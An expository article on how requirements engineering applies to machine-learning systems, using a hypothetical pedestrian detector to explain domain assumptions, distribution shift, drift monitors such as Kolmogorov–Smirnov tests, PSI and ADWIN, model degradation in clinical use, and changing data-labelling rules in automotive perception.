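# How Requirements Change in Machine-Learning Systems

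## What a requirement is and what machine learning adds to it

A requirement states what a system must do or how well it must do it. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that covers finding out what people need, writing it down, checking it and keeping it up to date. The field developed around programs that people write line by line. In a machine-learning system, much of the behaviour comes instead from a model, a mathematical function that a training procedure has fitted to examples. The examples, the labels people attach to them, the model and the laws that apply to the product all change over time, and any of them can change while the others stay the same.

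A pedestrian detector for cars uses a model to mark people in camera images. A second, conventionally programmed component brakes when the model marks somebody close ahead. As an illustrative requirement, the detector must find at least 95% of pedestrians. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) built a braking system with this design in a driving simulator to study how its requirements fail.

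### Zave and Jackson's account

The standard vocabulary comes from "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", a 1997 article by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. They separate the machine, which is the computer and software that developers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine will act on. In a later summary of the article, Zave calls the environment the only thing that matters for requirements.

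On this account, a requirement is a condition in the world that the system must bring about or maintain. A specification describes how the system must behave to meet the requirement. A domain assumption is a belief about the world that must be true for the specified behavior to meet the requirement. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from the article, sorts the three by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications express wishes, while domain assumptions state what is true with or without the machine.

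Written K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirements, as in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012), the relation between them is

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from K and S alone. K and S must also be consistent with each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Without that condition, as *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015) points out, every inconsistent specification would count as a solution. Some authors use a different letter for K. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses E for the environment, as does *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021), which applies the formula to systems with learned components. Bennaceur and colleagues use D.

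Jackson illustrates the relation with a lift. The customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The software can only set the direction of the motor, switch the motor on and off, and read sensors in the shaft. Whether these actions bring the car to the floor depends on facts about the lift. With the motor on and set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds. The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inch above it. Once the motor stops, the car rises another 8 inches. The specification can therefore be to start the motor upwards, wait for the sensor at the requested floor to come on, and then stop the motor. The car then coasts from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inch below it.

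Now suppose that wear lengthens the coasting distance to 14 inches. The software still meets its specification, but passengers face a step of nearly six inches. R no longer follows because one member of K has become false.

*From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, describes a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed in the rain at Warsaw. The cause may have been the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway, which is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde's own example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to leave, but on a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine. He adds that assumptions tend to be more volatile than other statements about the world, and that when one fails, a written argument from K and S to R shows which specifications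 have to change.

### Ordinary software changes too

Requirements change even in conventional software. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, advises developers never to treat the statement of a problem as fixed. Users who try a prototype think of new things they want, and delivering a finished system changes the situation it was meant to improve. The same software can also meet its requirement in one place and fail to meet it in another. Easterbrook's example is a password lock that keeps strangers out of an office but fails in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

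The best-known general account of changing requirements comes from Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system and, from 1974 on, proposed a series of "laws of software evolution". They apply to programs embedded in some human activity, not programs that solve a fixed mathematical problem. Under the law of continuing change, such a program becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Under another law, its structure grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent that. These are generalisations from observed projects, not physical laws, but they are enough to show that changing requirements did not begin with machine learning.

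### When behaviour comes from examples

A specification of the detector in Jackson's sense would define which patterns of pixels call for a mark, but nobody can write one. Developers instead collect many thousands of images, pay people to draw a box around each pedestrian, and train a model on the result. Part of the specification is therefore in the images and boxes, and Bennaceur and colleagues accordingly describe S in such systems as often underspecified.

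This makes an old problem with vague words more important. Jackson warned that an everyday noun may be too vague to build a requirement on, and asked whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight in an airline system. The detector has the same problem with "pedestrian", since it is unclear whether the word covers somebody in a wheelchair or a child half hidden behind a parked car. An analyst on a conventional project settles the question in a definition, but in a learned system the labellers settle it case by case, perhaps differently on different days, and the model learns from their answers. The unusual cases can matter a great deal. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) recounts how, in March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group did not attempt to brake and fatally injured a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the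 street away from any crossing.

Choosing data also builds in domain assumptions. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sensor that detects electric arcs in a switchboard. By choosing the training and test data, the developers fix the context in which the sensor will work, whether or not they write that context down. Mostly they do not. *Synergy between Machine/Deep Learning and Software Engineering* (2020), a review of 891 studies, found that researchers rarely used the word "assumption", and that an assumption could hold for one dataset but fail for another, and could change over time. For the detector, K includes the beliefs that the collected images resemble the streets where customers will drive and that the labels are right.

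One can deduce whether the lift will stop level with the floor, but one has to measure whether the detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians. The detector's requirement also allows some misses. As Heyn and colleagues observe, a component that keeps to its promised accuracy counts as fulfilling its requirements even when it misses an object. The measurement is uncertain too. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 955 of them. If those pedestrians are a fair random sample, the true rate is between about 94.2% and 96.8%, with 95% confidence, so the detector may still fall short of its requirement after passing the test. Requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases" were known to be difficult before machine learning made them common. Van Lamsweerde noted that they greatly complicate the argument from specification to requirement, and that little support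 existed for handling them.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. A detector that marked every object as a person would find 100% of pedestrians, but it would also make the car brake for every object. This is why the typical safety requirement for emergency braking that Heyn and colleagues cite rules out unwanted braking. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models to label events in road videos and checked the output against 243 logical rules, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. At every confidence cut-off the researchers tried, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule. Nobody had built the rules into the models, and some of the training data broke them too, so the result is weak evidence of what is achievable, but it does show how often a model can violate a requirement that its developers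 never measured.

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019) was an early attempt to say what all this means for requirements engineers. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. One, with over 20 years of experience, regarded predictive power as a functional requirement (a requirement on what the system does), though an engineer might have classed it as a quality requirement. The choice of measure then becomes part of the requirement. Another interviewee explained that if 10% of the entries in a dataset are errors, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate but useless, because it finds none of them.

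Vogelsang and Borg also proposed data requirements as a new class, to be specified and validated as carefully as code. The most experienced of their four interviewees disagreed. He said that specifying requirements on data would not help, because the data scientist has to make the most of whatever data there is. Each view fits some cases. A carmaker that needs images of snow can send out a camera car, but a bank cannot order more loan defaults for its records. Four interviews are too few to show which situation is more common, and the study is better read as a list of problems than as a survey of practice.

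Developers can check performance on the training data as soon as training ends, but Vogelsang and Borg wrote that a specification can only give performance in operation as a desired value, which somebody has to assess while the system runs. Because the characteristics of real data may change, checking requirements becomes a continuous activity, with regular retraining. In the older view in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, by contrast, requirements engineering is complete once the engineers have found a suitable K and S, and the rest is largely implementation.

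Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives the recent form of the argument (SDLC stands for software development lifecycle). The behaviour of a system depends on a whole configuration c: the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions of the model's input features, the model's weights, any prompts, and the computing environment. A specification consists of an evaluation dataset, a set of measures such as accuracy or delay, and a threshold for each measure. The configurations that meet every threshold form the acceptance region A(S), and the aim of the whole life cycle is to keep

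c<sub>t</sub> ∈ A(S<sub>t</sub>) at every time t

Both sides of the formula carry the subscript t because the configuration and the specification both change over time. The specification's data and thresholds have to keep up with the environment and the regulator's demands. Alenezi's S covers more than Zave and Jackson's, since its thresholds express the requirement (R) and its evaluation dataset stands in for domain knowledge (K). A good score on that dataset matters only if the dataset still resembles the world. If the world changes and the dataset doesn't, a system can still satisfy the formula after it has stopped meeting the requirement in practice. The account synthesizes earlier literature without new data, and Alenezi grants that researchers have established the direction of the change in software development far better than its size.

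### Six stages, each with its own requirements

Descriptions of the machine-learning life cycle divide it into different stages. Giunchiglia and colleagues list data curation, model creation, training, testing and deployment, and remark that developers often treat the dataset as static while they adjust the model. Treating labelling and monitoring as separate stages helps in following changes in requirements.

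| Stage | What its requirements govern | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which data developers gather, from where and with what permission | Images from every season and hour in which customers will drive |
| Labelling | What human labellers must mark, and how (annotation requirements) | A box around anyone pushing a bicycle |
| Training | Targets and limits for the model | A model small enough to process each image before the next arrives |
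| Testing | A measure, a threshold and a test set | At least 95% of the labelled pedestrians in the test images |
| Deployment | The operating domain, and behaviour outside it | Town streets, with a warning to the driver if dirt covers the lens |
| Monitoring | What to measure in use, and when to act on it | A monthly check of recorded drives, with retraining if the rate drops below 95% |

The operating domain is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and users, in which the system is meant to work. Car makers call it the "operational design domain". Non-functional requirements, which concern qualities such as safety, fairness, speed or transparency, tend to apply to several stages, so they don't fit in a single row. For example, to keep a model from discriminating, Vogelsang and Borg recommend that the requirements engineer name the protected characteristics at the outset, that the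 data scientist remove them from the training data or look for their influence in the trained model, and that someone check for bias again when the system is in operation.

Requirements at one stage can also conflict with the facts of another. An interviewee of Vogelsang and Borg described this problem with consent under European data protection law. He might know that a model will need about 20 of 100 personal attributes, but he learns which 20 only by training it. So he asks for consent to use all 100, and the legal department later tells him that he is illegally collecting 80 he does not use. In another project he mentioned, staff had entered the data to satisfy an incentive scheme that used the same records. The model looked good during development but was useless once deployed. Data collection had violated an unstated requirement, and testing could not reveal this because the test data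 came from the same records.

Monitoring the detector on the road is difficult because its output doesn't show which pedestrians it missed. Somebody has to label every pedestrian in the recorded drives, as labellers do for a test set, before anyone can count the misses and check the 95% figure.

### Three kinds of change

People say that "the requirements changed" of at least three different events.

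Somebody may revise R. Suppose the carmaker's safety team breaks down the test results by age and learns that the detector finds 97% of adults but only 77% of children. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the overall rate is still 95% and the detector passes. The team decides that 77% is too low and requires 95% for children as well. The detector now fails, although neither the model nor the streets have changed.

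K may stop being true. The developers collected their night images on lit streets and assumed that the streets would stay lit. A city then starts switching off its lamps after midnight. The requirement and the software have not changed, but the detector misses more people because the images are darker than those in its training data. A difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained or tested on is called a distribution shift.

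The system's behaviour can also change while R and K stay the same. Suppose the team compresses the model to fit a cheaper chip, and the new version finds 93% of the pedestrians in the same test images where the old one found 96%. The system now misses the 95% target, although neither the target nor the street lighting has changed.

The last two events look the same from outside because in both the detector starts to miss more people on the road. An easy first check is to run the deployed version on the original test images again. If it scores the same as its predecessor did, K is the more likely cause. If the score has dropped, the detector's behaviour has changed. The check can mislead, because the test images may not include the cases that now go wrong, and both events can happen at once.

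Revisions of R are also easy to miss because they can leave the text of the requirement unchanged. If the labelling team starts to count people on electric scooters as pedestrians, the document still reads "at least 95% of pedestrians", but the requirement now covers them too. Unless someone tells the people who maintain the test set about the new rule, the detector will keep passing the old requirement. The problems that requirements left out of date in this way cause later are called requirements debt.

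The kind of event does not determine the kind of repair. Bennaceur and colleagues distinguish three repairs: adapt the specification, for example through new data or a different decision threshold; refine the requirement to better capture what people need; or revise the domain assumptions to state explicitly where the system is supposed to work. Their simulated car failed to brake for some child pedestrians with a small apparent size, some people crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. They interpreted extreme fog as a sign that the developers had defined the operating domain too loosely. The carmaker with the dark streets has the same three options. It can collect night images and retrain, accept a lower rate after midnight, or declare unlit streets outside the operating domain. Excluding unlit streets is cheapest and immediately makes K, S ⊢ R valid again, but it makes pedestrians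 there no safer unless the car also warns the driver not to rely on the detector on those streets.

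## How a shift in the data breaks a requirement

When the city switched off its street lamps, the detector's images changed and a domain assumption became false. In statistical terms, the joint distribution P(x, y) changed, where x is an input and y is the right answer for it. For the detector, x is a camera image and y records whether it contains a pedestrian. The distribution factors in two ways:

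P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) describes which images the camera takes, and P(y | x) describes which answer is right for a given image. P(y) is how often pedestrians appear, and P(x | y) describes what images with and without pedestrians look like. The usual names for types of shift depend on which of these factors changes (Holzinger and Colletti, *Drift Happens*, 2026).

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The detector receives more dark images, for instance, but a dark image of a person still shows a person. In label shift, P(y) changes. If the car moves from a town to country roads, fewer images contain people. Many authors also require P(x | y) to stay the same, so that the people who do appear look as they did before. In concept shift, or concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same image now has a different correct answer, as when the carmaker decides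 to count people on electric scooters as pedestrians.

Whether a shift breaks a requirement depends on what the requirement measures. Recall is the share of actual pedestrians that the detector finds. It depends on what pedestrians look like, not on how many there are, so a pure label shift cannot break the 95% requirement. But a label shift can break a requirement on precision, the share of the detector's marks that are right. Suppose the detector marks somebody in 95% of the images with a pedestrian and in 1% of the images without one. In town, where 100 of every 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, it makes 95 correct marks and 9 false ones, so its precision is 91%. On country roads, where only 20 of every 1,000 images contain a pedestrian, it makes 19 correct marks and about 10 false ones, and its precision drops to 66%.

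Real shifts are often mixtures, and the names are easy to misapply. *Dynamic domain analysis for predicting concept drift in engineering AI-enabled software* (Shahzad, Barzamini and colleagues, 2025) treats Halloween as an occasion for concept drift in "pedestrian". But a child dressed as a ghost is still a pedestrian, so the costume changes P(x) and the shift is covariate by the definition above. The difference matters for testing, because tests on images can detect unusual costumes but not a new rule about scooters.

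### The detector by day and by night

Suppose that the detector finds 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. If a share q of its encounters with pedestrians happens at night, the overall rate in per cent is

98(1 − q) + 80q = 98 − 18q

In the developers' test images, one encounter in ten is at night, so the detector scores 96.2% and passes. In winter the share rises to 30%, the score drops to 92.6%, and the detector fails. If q is the share of encounters at night, the detector meets the 95% requirement only when 98 − 18q is at least 95, so q can be at most 1/6, or about 16.7%. The model and the requirement haven't changed, and the detector is no worse at night than when it passed. In Zave and Jackson's terms, K contained an unwritten assumption that at most one encounter in six happens at night.

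These figures are invented, but real detectors have a similar gap. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports how two detectors trained only on daytime street images performed on day and night images from the same dataset. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine detector settings that range from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. The first detector, Pedestron, had a miss rate of 14% by day and 20% at night. For YOLO, a widely used object detector, it was 15% and 19%. On the dataset's easier "Reasonable" subset, Pedestron's miss rate rose from 4% by day to 11% at night.

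The obvious response is to retrain the model on night images. With 30% of encounters at night, the detector must find 88% at night to reach 95% overall, provided it still finds 98% by day. If retraining lowers the day rate by one point, the night rate has to be 90.3%. When George and colleagues trained Pedestron further on 4,000 real night images, its overall miss rate at night fell from 20% to 14%, the same as its original rate by day. On the easier subset it fell to 7%, still above the 4% by day.

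The benefit of retraining depends on how much the images still show. *AegisBench* (2026) audited detectors that search for people from the air, and the performance of all three types of network collapsed in simulated low light. Adding darkened images to the training data helped, even at a level of darkness that the training data did not include. But at that level, the retrained detectors still found only between one in seventeen and one in five people.

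The carmaker can also declare night driving outside the operating domain. The rate inside the domain then returns to 98%, but three in ten encounters no longer fall under any requirement.

A third response is to require 95% in each condition separately, as the safety team did for children. The detector would then have failed before release, because 80% at night is too low whatever the share of night driving. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, takes this approach in its automatic emergency braking standard, which requires systems to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

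Separate thresholds need more test data. If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and a tenth of them appear at night, the night detection rate is measured on only 100 people. That is enough to expose this fault, since finding 80 of them puts the true rate between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. It is too few to show that a better detector meets the requirement, because even finding 96 would be compatible with a true rate of 90%. Dividing the test set further by rain, age and distance soon leaves almost nobody in some groups.

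The carmaker could also lower the confidence that the model needs at night before it marks something as a person. The car would then detect more people but also brake falsely more often. This changes the specification, although engineers use the word "threshold" for this setting too.

### Detecting a shift in the inputs

If nobody has set separate thresholds, the carmaker has to notice that the mix of conditions has changed. Comparing new inputs with old ones is the easiest way to do this because it needs no labels.

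A two-sample test asks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly come from the same distribution. The carmaker first picks a reference sample, such as the original test images, and a feature to measure, such as average brightness. It then collects a window of recent images and measures the same feature. For each brightness b, it works out what fraction of the reference images are darker than b, and what fraction of the recent ones are. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is the largest gap between these two fractions:

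D = max<sub>b</sub> |F<sub>ref</sub>(b) − F<sub>new</sub>(b)|

For large samples of n and m images, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if D exceeds 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)). Suppose brightness cleanly separates night images from day images, and the share of images taken at night equals the share of encounters that happen at night. If that share rises from 10% to 30%, D is 0.20. The test then raises an alarm with 1,000 images in each sample, where the limit is 0.061, but not with 50, where the limit is 0.27. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise found that detection rates in practice generally rose with the size of the window, though by amounts that varied with the model, the method and the dataset.

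Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 images on each side, the limit drops to 0.006, so a rise in the night share from 10% to 11% sets off the alarm, although the detector's rate has only slipped from 96.2% to 96.0%. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so a test that treats them as independent will raise too many alarms. A carmaker that tests 100 features at the 5% level should also expect about five alarms when nothing has changed.

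Banks have long used a different measure, the population stability index (PSI). The user sorts the feature into bins and compares the expected share e<sub>i</sub> in each bin with the actual share a<sub>i</sub>:

PSI = Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>i</sub>) ln(a<sub>i</sub>/e<sub>i</sub>)

With one bin for day and one for night, if the share of night data rises from 10% to 30%, the population stability index is (0.7 − 0.9) ln(0.7/0.9) + (0.3 − 0.1) ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.27. By convention, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a large change. These limits are unrelated to the requirement, as the detector's figures show.

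| Share of encounters at night | Pedestrians found | D | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.1% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10% (reference) | 96.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 16.7% | 95.0% | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 94.4% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 92.6% | 0.20 | 0.27 |

At a night share of 20%, the detector already breaks its requirement, but the index still indicates little change. At 5%, the detector does better than in the original test, yet the index has almost the same value as at 16.7%. An engineer who knows the two rates can set the alarm at the correct night share, 16.7%, but learning those rates requires testing the detector separately by day and by night.

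### Detecting a shift in the errors

If labels are available, the carmaker can monitor the misses directly. ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, works on a stream of results, here 0 for a pedestrian found and 1 for a pedestrian missed. It keeps a window of the n most recent results. As new results arrive, it cuts the window at different points into an older part with n<sub>0</sub> results and a newer part with n<sub>1</sub>, and compares the miss rates of the two parts. In the basic version, it raises an alarm and discards the older part if the rates differ by more than

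ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n<sub>0</sub> + 1/n<sub>1</sub>

The user chooses δ, which limits false alarms. While the miss rate is steady, the window grows and ADWIN becomes sensitive to small changes. After an alarm, the window shrinks so that old results no longer influence the estimate.

When the night share rises from 10% to 30%, the miss rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. With δ = 0.05 and two parts of equal length, this gap of 3.6 percentage points exceeds ε only once each part contains about 11,000 labelled pedestrians. A refined formula that accounts for the rarity of misses reduces this to about 2,900.

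ADWIN reacts to changes in the miss rate in either direction, regardless of the requirement, so it never flags a detector that has missed 7% of pedestrians since its first day on the road. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a definition that suits a requirement better. It counts a shift as harmful only if the model's average loss in use exceeds its loss under nominal conditions, in which it is known to work, by more than an allowed margin. For the detector, the nominal miss rate is 3.8% and the requirement allows 5%, so the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

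### Alarms without failures and failures without alarms

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested how often input alarms coincide with real damage. They used models that classify rows of a table and 14 datasets, each with a known shift. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which made seven shifts harmful and seven benign. On one benign shift, in census data on income, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet twelve of the fifteen standard detectors raised an alarm in every trial. One of these twelve, a two-sample test on the model's internal features, caught at least 91% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful datasets, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign ones.

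Nguyen and colleagues' own monitor does better. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new data while staying right on a labelled reference set. If the model can do both easily, the new data probably differ from the old in a way that matters. The monitor never raised an alarm on the benign shift in the income data, but it did almost every time on two other benign shifts. The researchers argue that no monitor of input features can be perfect, because accuracy depends on how much of the data moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, while the monitor reacts to movement anywhere.

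The 4.8-point cutoff for "benign" shifts is a statistical convenience, and a requirement may need a different one. One of the "benign" shifts lowered performance by 4.5 points, which would be more than enough to take the pedestrian detector from 96.2% to below 95%.

*WATCH* (2025) reports a similar false alarm in data on medical spending. The model predicts a range that is supposed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. After the inputs shifted, the range contained the true value more often than before, but a standard monitor still raised an alarm. A modified monitor that first adjusts for mild changes in the inputs did not.

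Concept shift produces the reverse error. Suppose the carmaker's new rule counts scooter riders as pedestrians, and they make up 5% of all pedestrians under that rule. The detector learned to ignore scooter riders and finds only 40% of them, so its overall detection rate falls from 96.2% to 93.4%. Every test on the images gives the same result as before, because the images are the same. Error monitoring won't detect the change either if the labellers still follow the old rule.

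Evidence of such a change has to come from outside the camera data. Shahzad, Barzamini and colleagues looked for it in social media and news by tracking the words and image features associated with "pedestrian". Their system detected changes around Halloween and around particular car accidents, but its accuracy varied when larger events happened at the same time.

An input test can also miss a covariate shift if it measures the wrong feature. If bars stay open later and more people walk home in the dark, but cars drive at the same hours, the average brightness of the images hardly changes. Yet a larger share of encounters with pedestrians happens at night, so the detector misses more people.

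### Late and missing labels

Error monitoring avoids these problems only when the labels are correct and arrive in time. If the carmaker labels 1,000 pedestrians a month, the refined version of ADWIN needs almost three months of results after the change to detect the fall from 96.2% to 92.6%, and winter may be over by then.

The choice of which recordings to label can hide the failure. If labellers see only the recordings in which the car braked, most misses are left out of the sample, because a car usually doesn't brake for a pedestrian it fails to detect. The measured detection rate is then close to 100%. Banks have a similar problem, because a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it grants the loan.

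Some researchers replace the missing labels with estimates. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues in which a second model learns to predict the first model's errors. A monitor tracks these predicted errors, which can separate harmful from harmless changes in the inputs. But the second model learned from old labels, so its predictions would also become unreliable if what counts as an error changed.

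### How much models degrade in use

Few studies follow an unchanged model through real use. One of them, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), followed four clinical models in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each model made between 68,000 and 1,240,000 predictions. Nobody retrained the models or changed their inputs or thresholds during that time.

Kopanitsa tracked two properties, AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. The calibration slope shows whether the predicted risks are of the right size. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model, and below 1 if high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The table gives both properties at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

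| Model | Delay before the outcome is known | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk from medical images | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

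All four got worse. For models A and B, a requirement on AUROC would have raised little concern in the first six months, even though the calibration slope had already fallen by 0.13. Hospitals compare the predicted risk with a fixed threshold to decide which patients need attention, so a model that still ranks patients well can flag too many or too few of them for the ward team.

The decline coincided with changes in how staff and computers produced the data. Calibration was worse in periods when more input fields were empty or data arrived late, and these associations held in all 12 versions of the statistical analysis. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with calibration. A hospital can see missing fields and delays as soon as the model runs, so it can monitor them while it waits for outcomes, but this monitoring has the same weaknesses as other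 input alarms.

The study covers one organisation, has one author and leaves the four systems anonymous. It also excluded models that staff retrained often, so it describes what happens without maintenance and cannot show how fast a typical clinical model declines. Models A and B pose a further problem because their warnings go to staff who can act on them. If treatment prevents the predicted deterioration, a useful warning is recorded as false, and the model appears to have become worse.

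Most other evidence comes from replaying old data in chronological order. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detection over four successive periods. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 24% to 30% between the first period and the last. A model that was never updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than this one, but they declined too. The steepest fall came when the share of fraudulent transactions dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers F1 even if the model catches the same fraction of it, but a drop of this size can lower F1 by at most about 10%, so label shift explains only part of the fall.

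Fast decline is easiest to understand when someone is trying to evade the model. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors for domain names generated by malware. Detectors trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but became much worse within one or two years, as new generating algorithms appeared.

Holzinger and Colletti asked whether a good test score protects a model against later decline. They trained each model on all data up to some date and tested it on later periods. One task was to tell male from female students in 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which pick out local details in an image, were the most accurate on the period covered by their training data, at up to 92.8%, but lost up to 13.9 points on later years. The smallest of the simpler networks reached only about 69% and lost 7.1 points. The convolutional networks were still more accurate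 on average, but their lead disappeared when the gap between the training and test periods was long enough. In a second task, sorting scientific abstracts by subject, most types of model lost only about 3 points on later years. Developers choosing between models should therefore compare them on data that is newer than the training data by the planned interval between updates.

### What to change after an alarm

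Most work on drift assumes that an alarm should lead to a change in the model. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give an unusually explicit rule for making that change. They replayed 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 and reviewed a credit model once a year. Their rule first measures input drift, as the average of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numerical features and a similar statistic for categories. If drift is low, the model stays as it is. If drift is moderate and the predicted risks have become inaccurate, the rule recalibrates the model by rescaling those risks. If drift is severe, the rule retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if its performance has already suffered. Compared with retraining every year, the version of the rule they selected cut the cost of updates by about 73%, with a modest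 loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers.

The saving is plausible, but it partly reflects hindsight, since Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds using the same years on which they evaluated the rule. A more serious weakness is that the rule checks input drift first, so it does nothing when a concept shift ruins the predictions without changing the inputs. The rule is also meant to keep performance stable from year to year, but a model that broke its requirement by the same amount every year would meet that goal.

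To find out what to change, an engineer can start by measuring the detector's rate separately for each condition, using recent images labelled under the current rule. If the detector still finds 98% by day and 80% at night, the mix of conditions has changed, and the assumption about night driving is false. If the night rate has dropped to 70%, either the night scenes have changed, for example through the loss of street lighting, or the deployed model has changed. If the rate is low under the current labelling rule but not under the old one, the requirement has changed and the model does not yet meet it.

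Whether to change the model, the assumption or the requirement depends on who walks at night and what else protects them if the detector fails. Drift statistics do not include this information, so the diagnosis alone is not enough to make the decision.

Regulators face the same choice. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars showed that braking systems still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In November 2026 the agency therefore proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal would keep the requirement that systems work in darkness but give carmakers two more years to sell new cars that do not meet it.

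## How rules for collecting and labelling data change

A carmaker building a system to detect people in the dark needs images taken in the dark, and somebody has to label the people in them. The rules for collecting and labelling these images tend to change during a project, because people often find gaps in the rules only when they look at the images.

### From the operating domain to the images

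Suppose the carmaker describes the operating domain by light (day or night), weather (dry, rain or snow) and road (town, country or motorway). This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. If a detector finds 96% of the pedestrians in a test, the test needs about 1,500 pedestrians for the 95% confidence interval for the true rate to lie entirely above 95%. Testing every combination to that standard takes 27,000 labelled pedestrians. If a test driver then finds that the detector fails in fog, and the carmaker adds fog as a fourth kind of weather, there are 24 combinations and the test set needs another 9,000 pedestrians in fog, including 1,500 on motorways at night.

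Companies therefore sample the operating domain selectively. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 people who work on perception software, which interprets data from a driving system's cameras and other sensors. One interviewee said that engineers can sort camera images by the conditions in the operating domain's description to see which conditions lack data. If the model does badly at night or in snow, they select more images from those conditions. Some images are hard to find. To train a model to recognise animals, for example, engineers first have to search the recorded drives for the few frames that contain one.

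Rare cases cause disproportionate trouble because an engineer who studies only the overall distribution of the data can miss them. Each newly found case requires more images and may raise a question that the labelling rules do not answer. In one project, labellers had to record whether another vehicle was in the same lane as the test car. An interviewee said that the answer is unclear when the test car is changing lanes or the road has double lane lines, and that these cases confused the labellers.

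The operating domain can change too. A safety engineer described a loop in which engineers test a driving function, find situations it handles badly, and add limits to the operating domain until the remaining risks are acceptable. Data requirements can therefore shrink as well as grow. If the carmaker excludes snow, it no longer needs six of the original 18 combinations, and the snow images it has already paid for become much less useful.

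### What carmakers and suppliers could not fix in advance

The safety engineer's account comes from *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the same interviews for findings on data, labelling and business relations, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The researchers held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with staff from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company, all active in the Swedish car industry.

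The interviewees found it hard to write requirements at the start. One expected to start with rough requirements and use road tests to learn how the car should behave. Another said that requirements at any level should reflect "your current best interpretation" and would change as people learned more about the system or as its surroundings changed. Breaking a requirement down was also difficult. One interviewee could use a requirement on the whole function to work out roughly how accurate the software had to be, but not how precisely labellers had to draw bounding boxes, because that depended on how the software worked.

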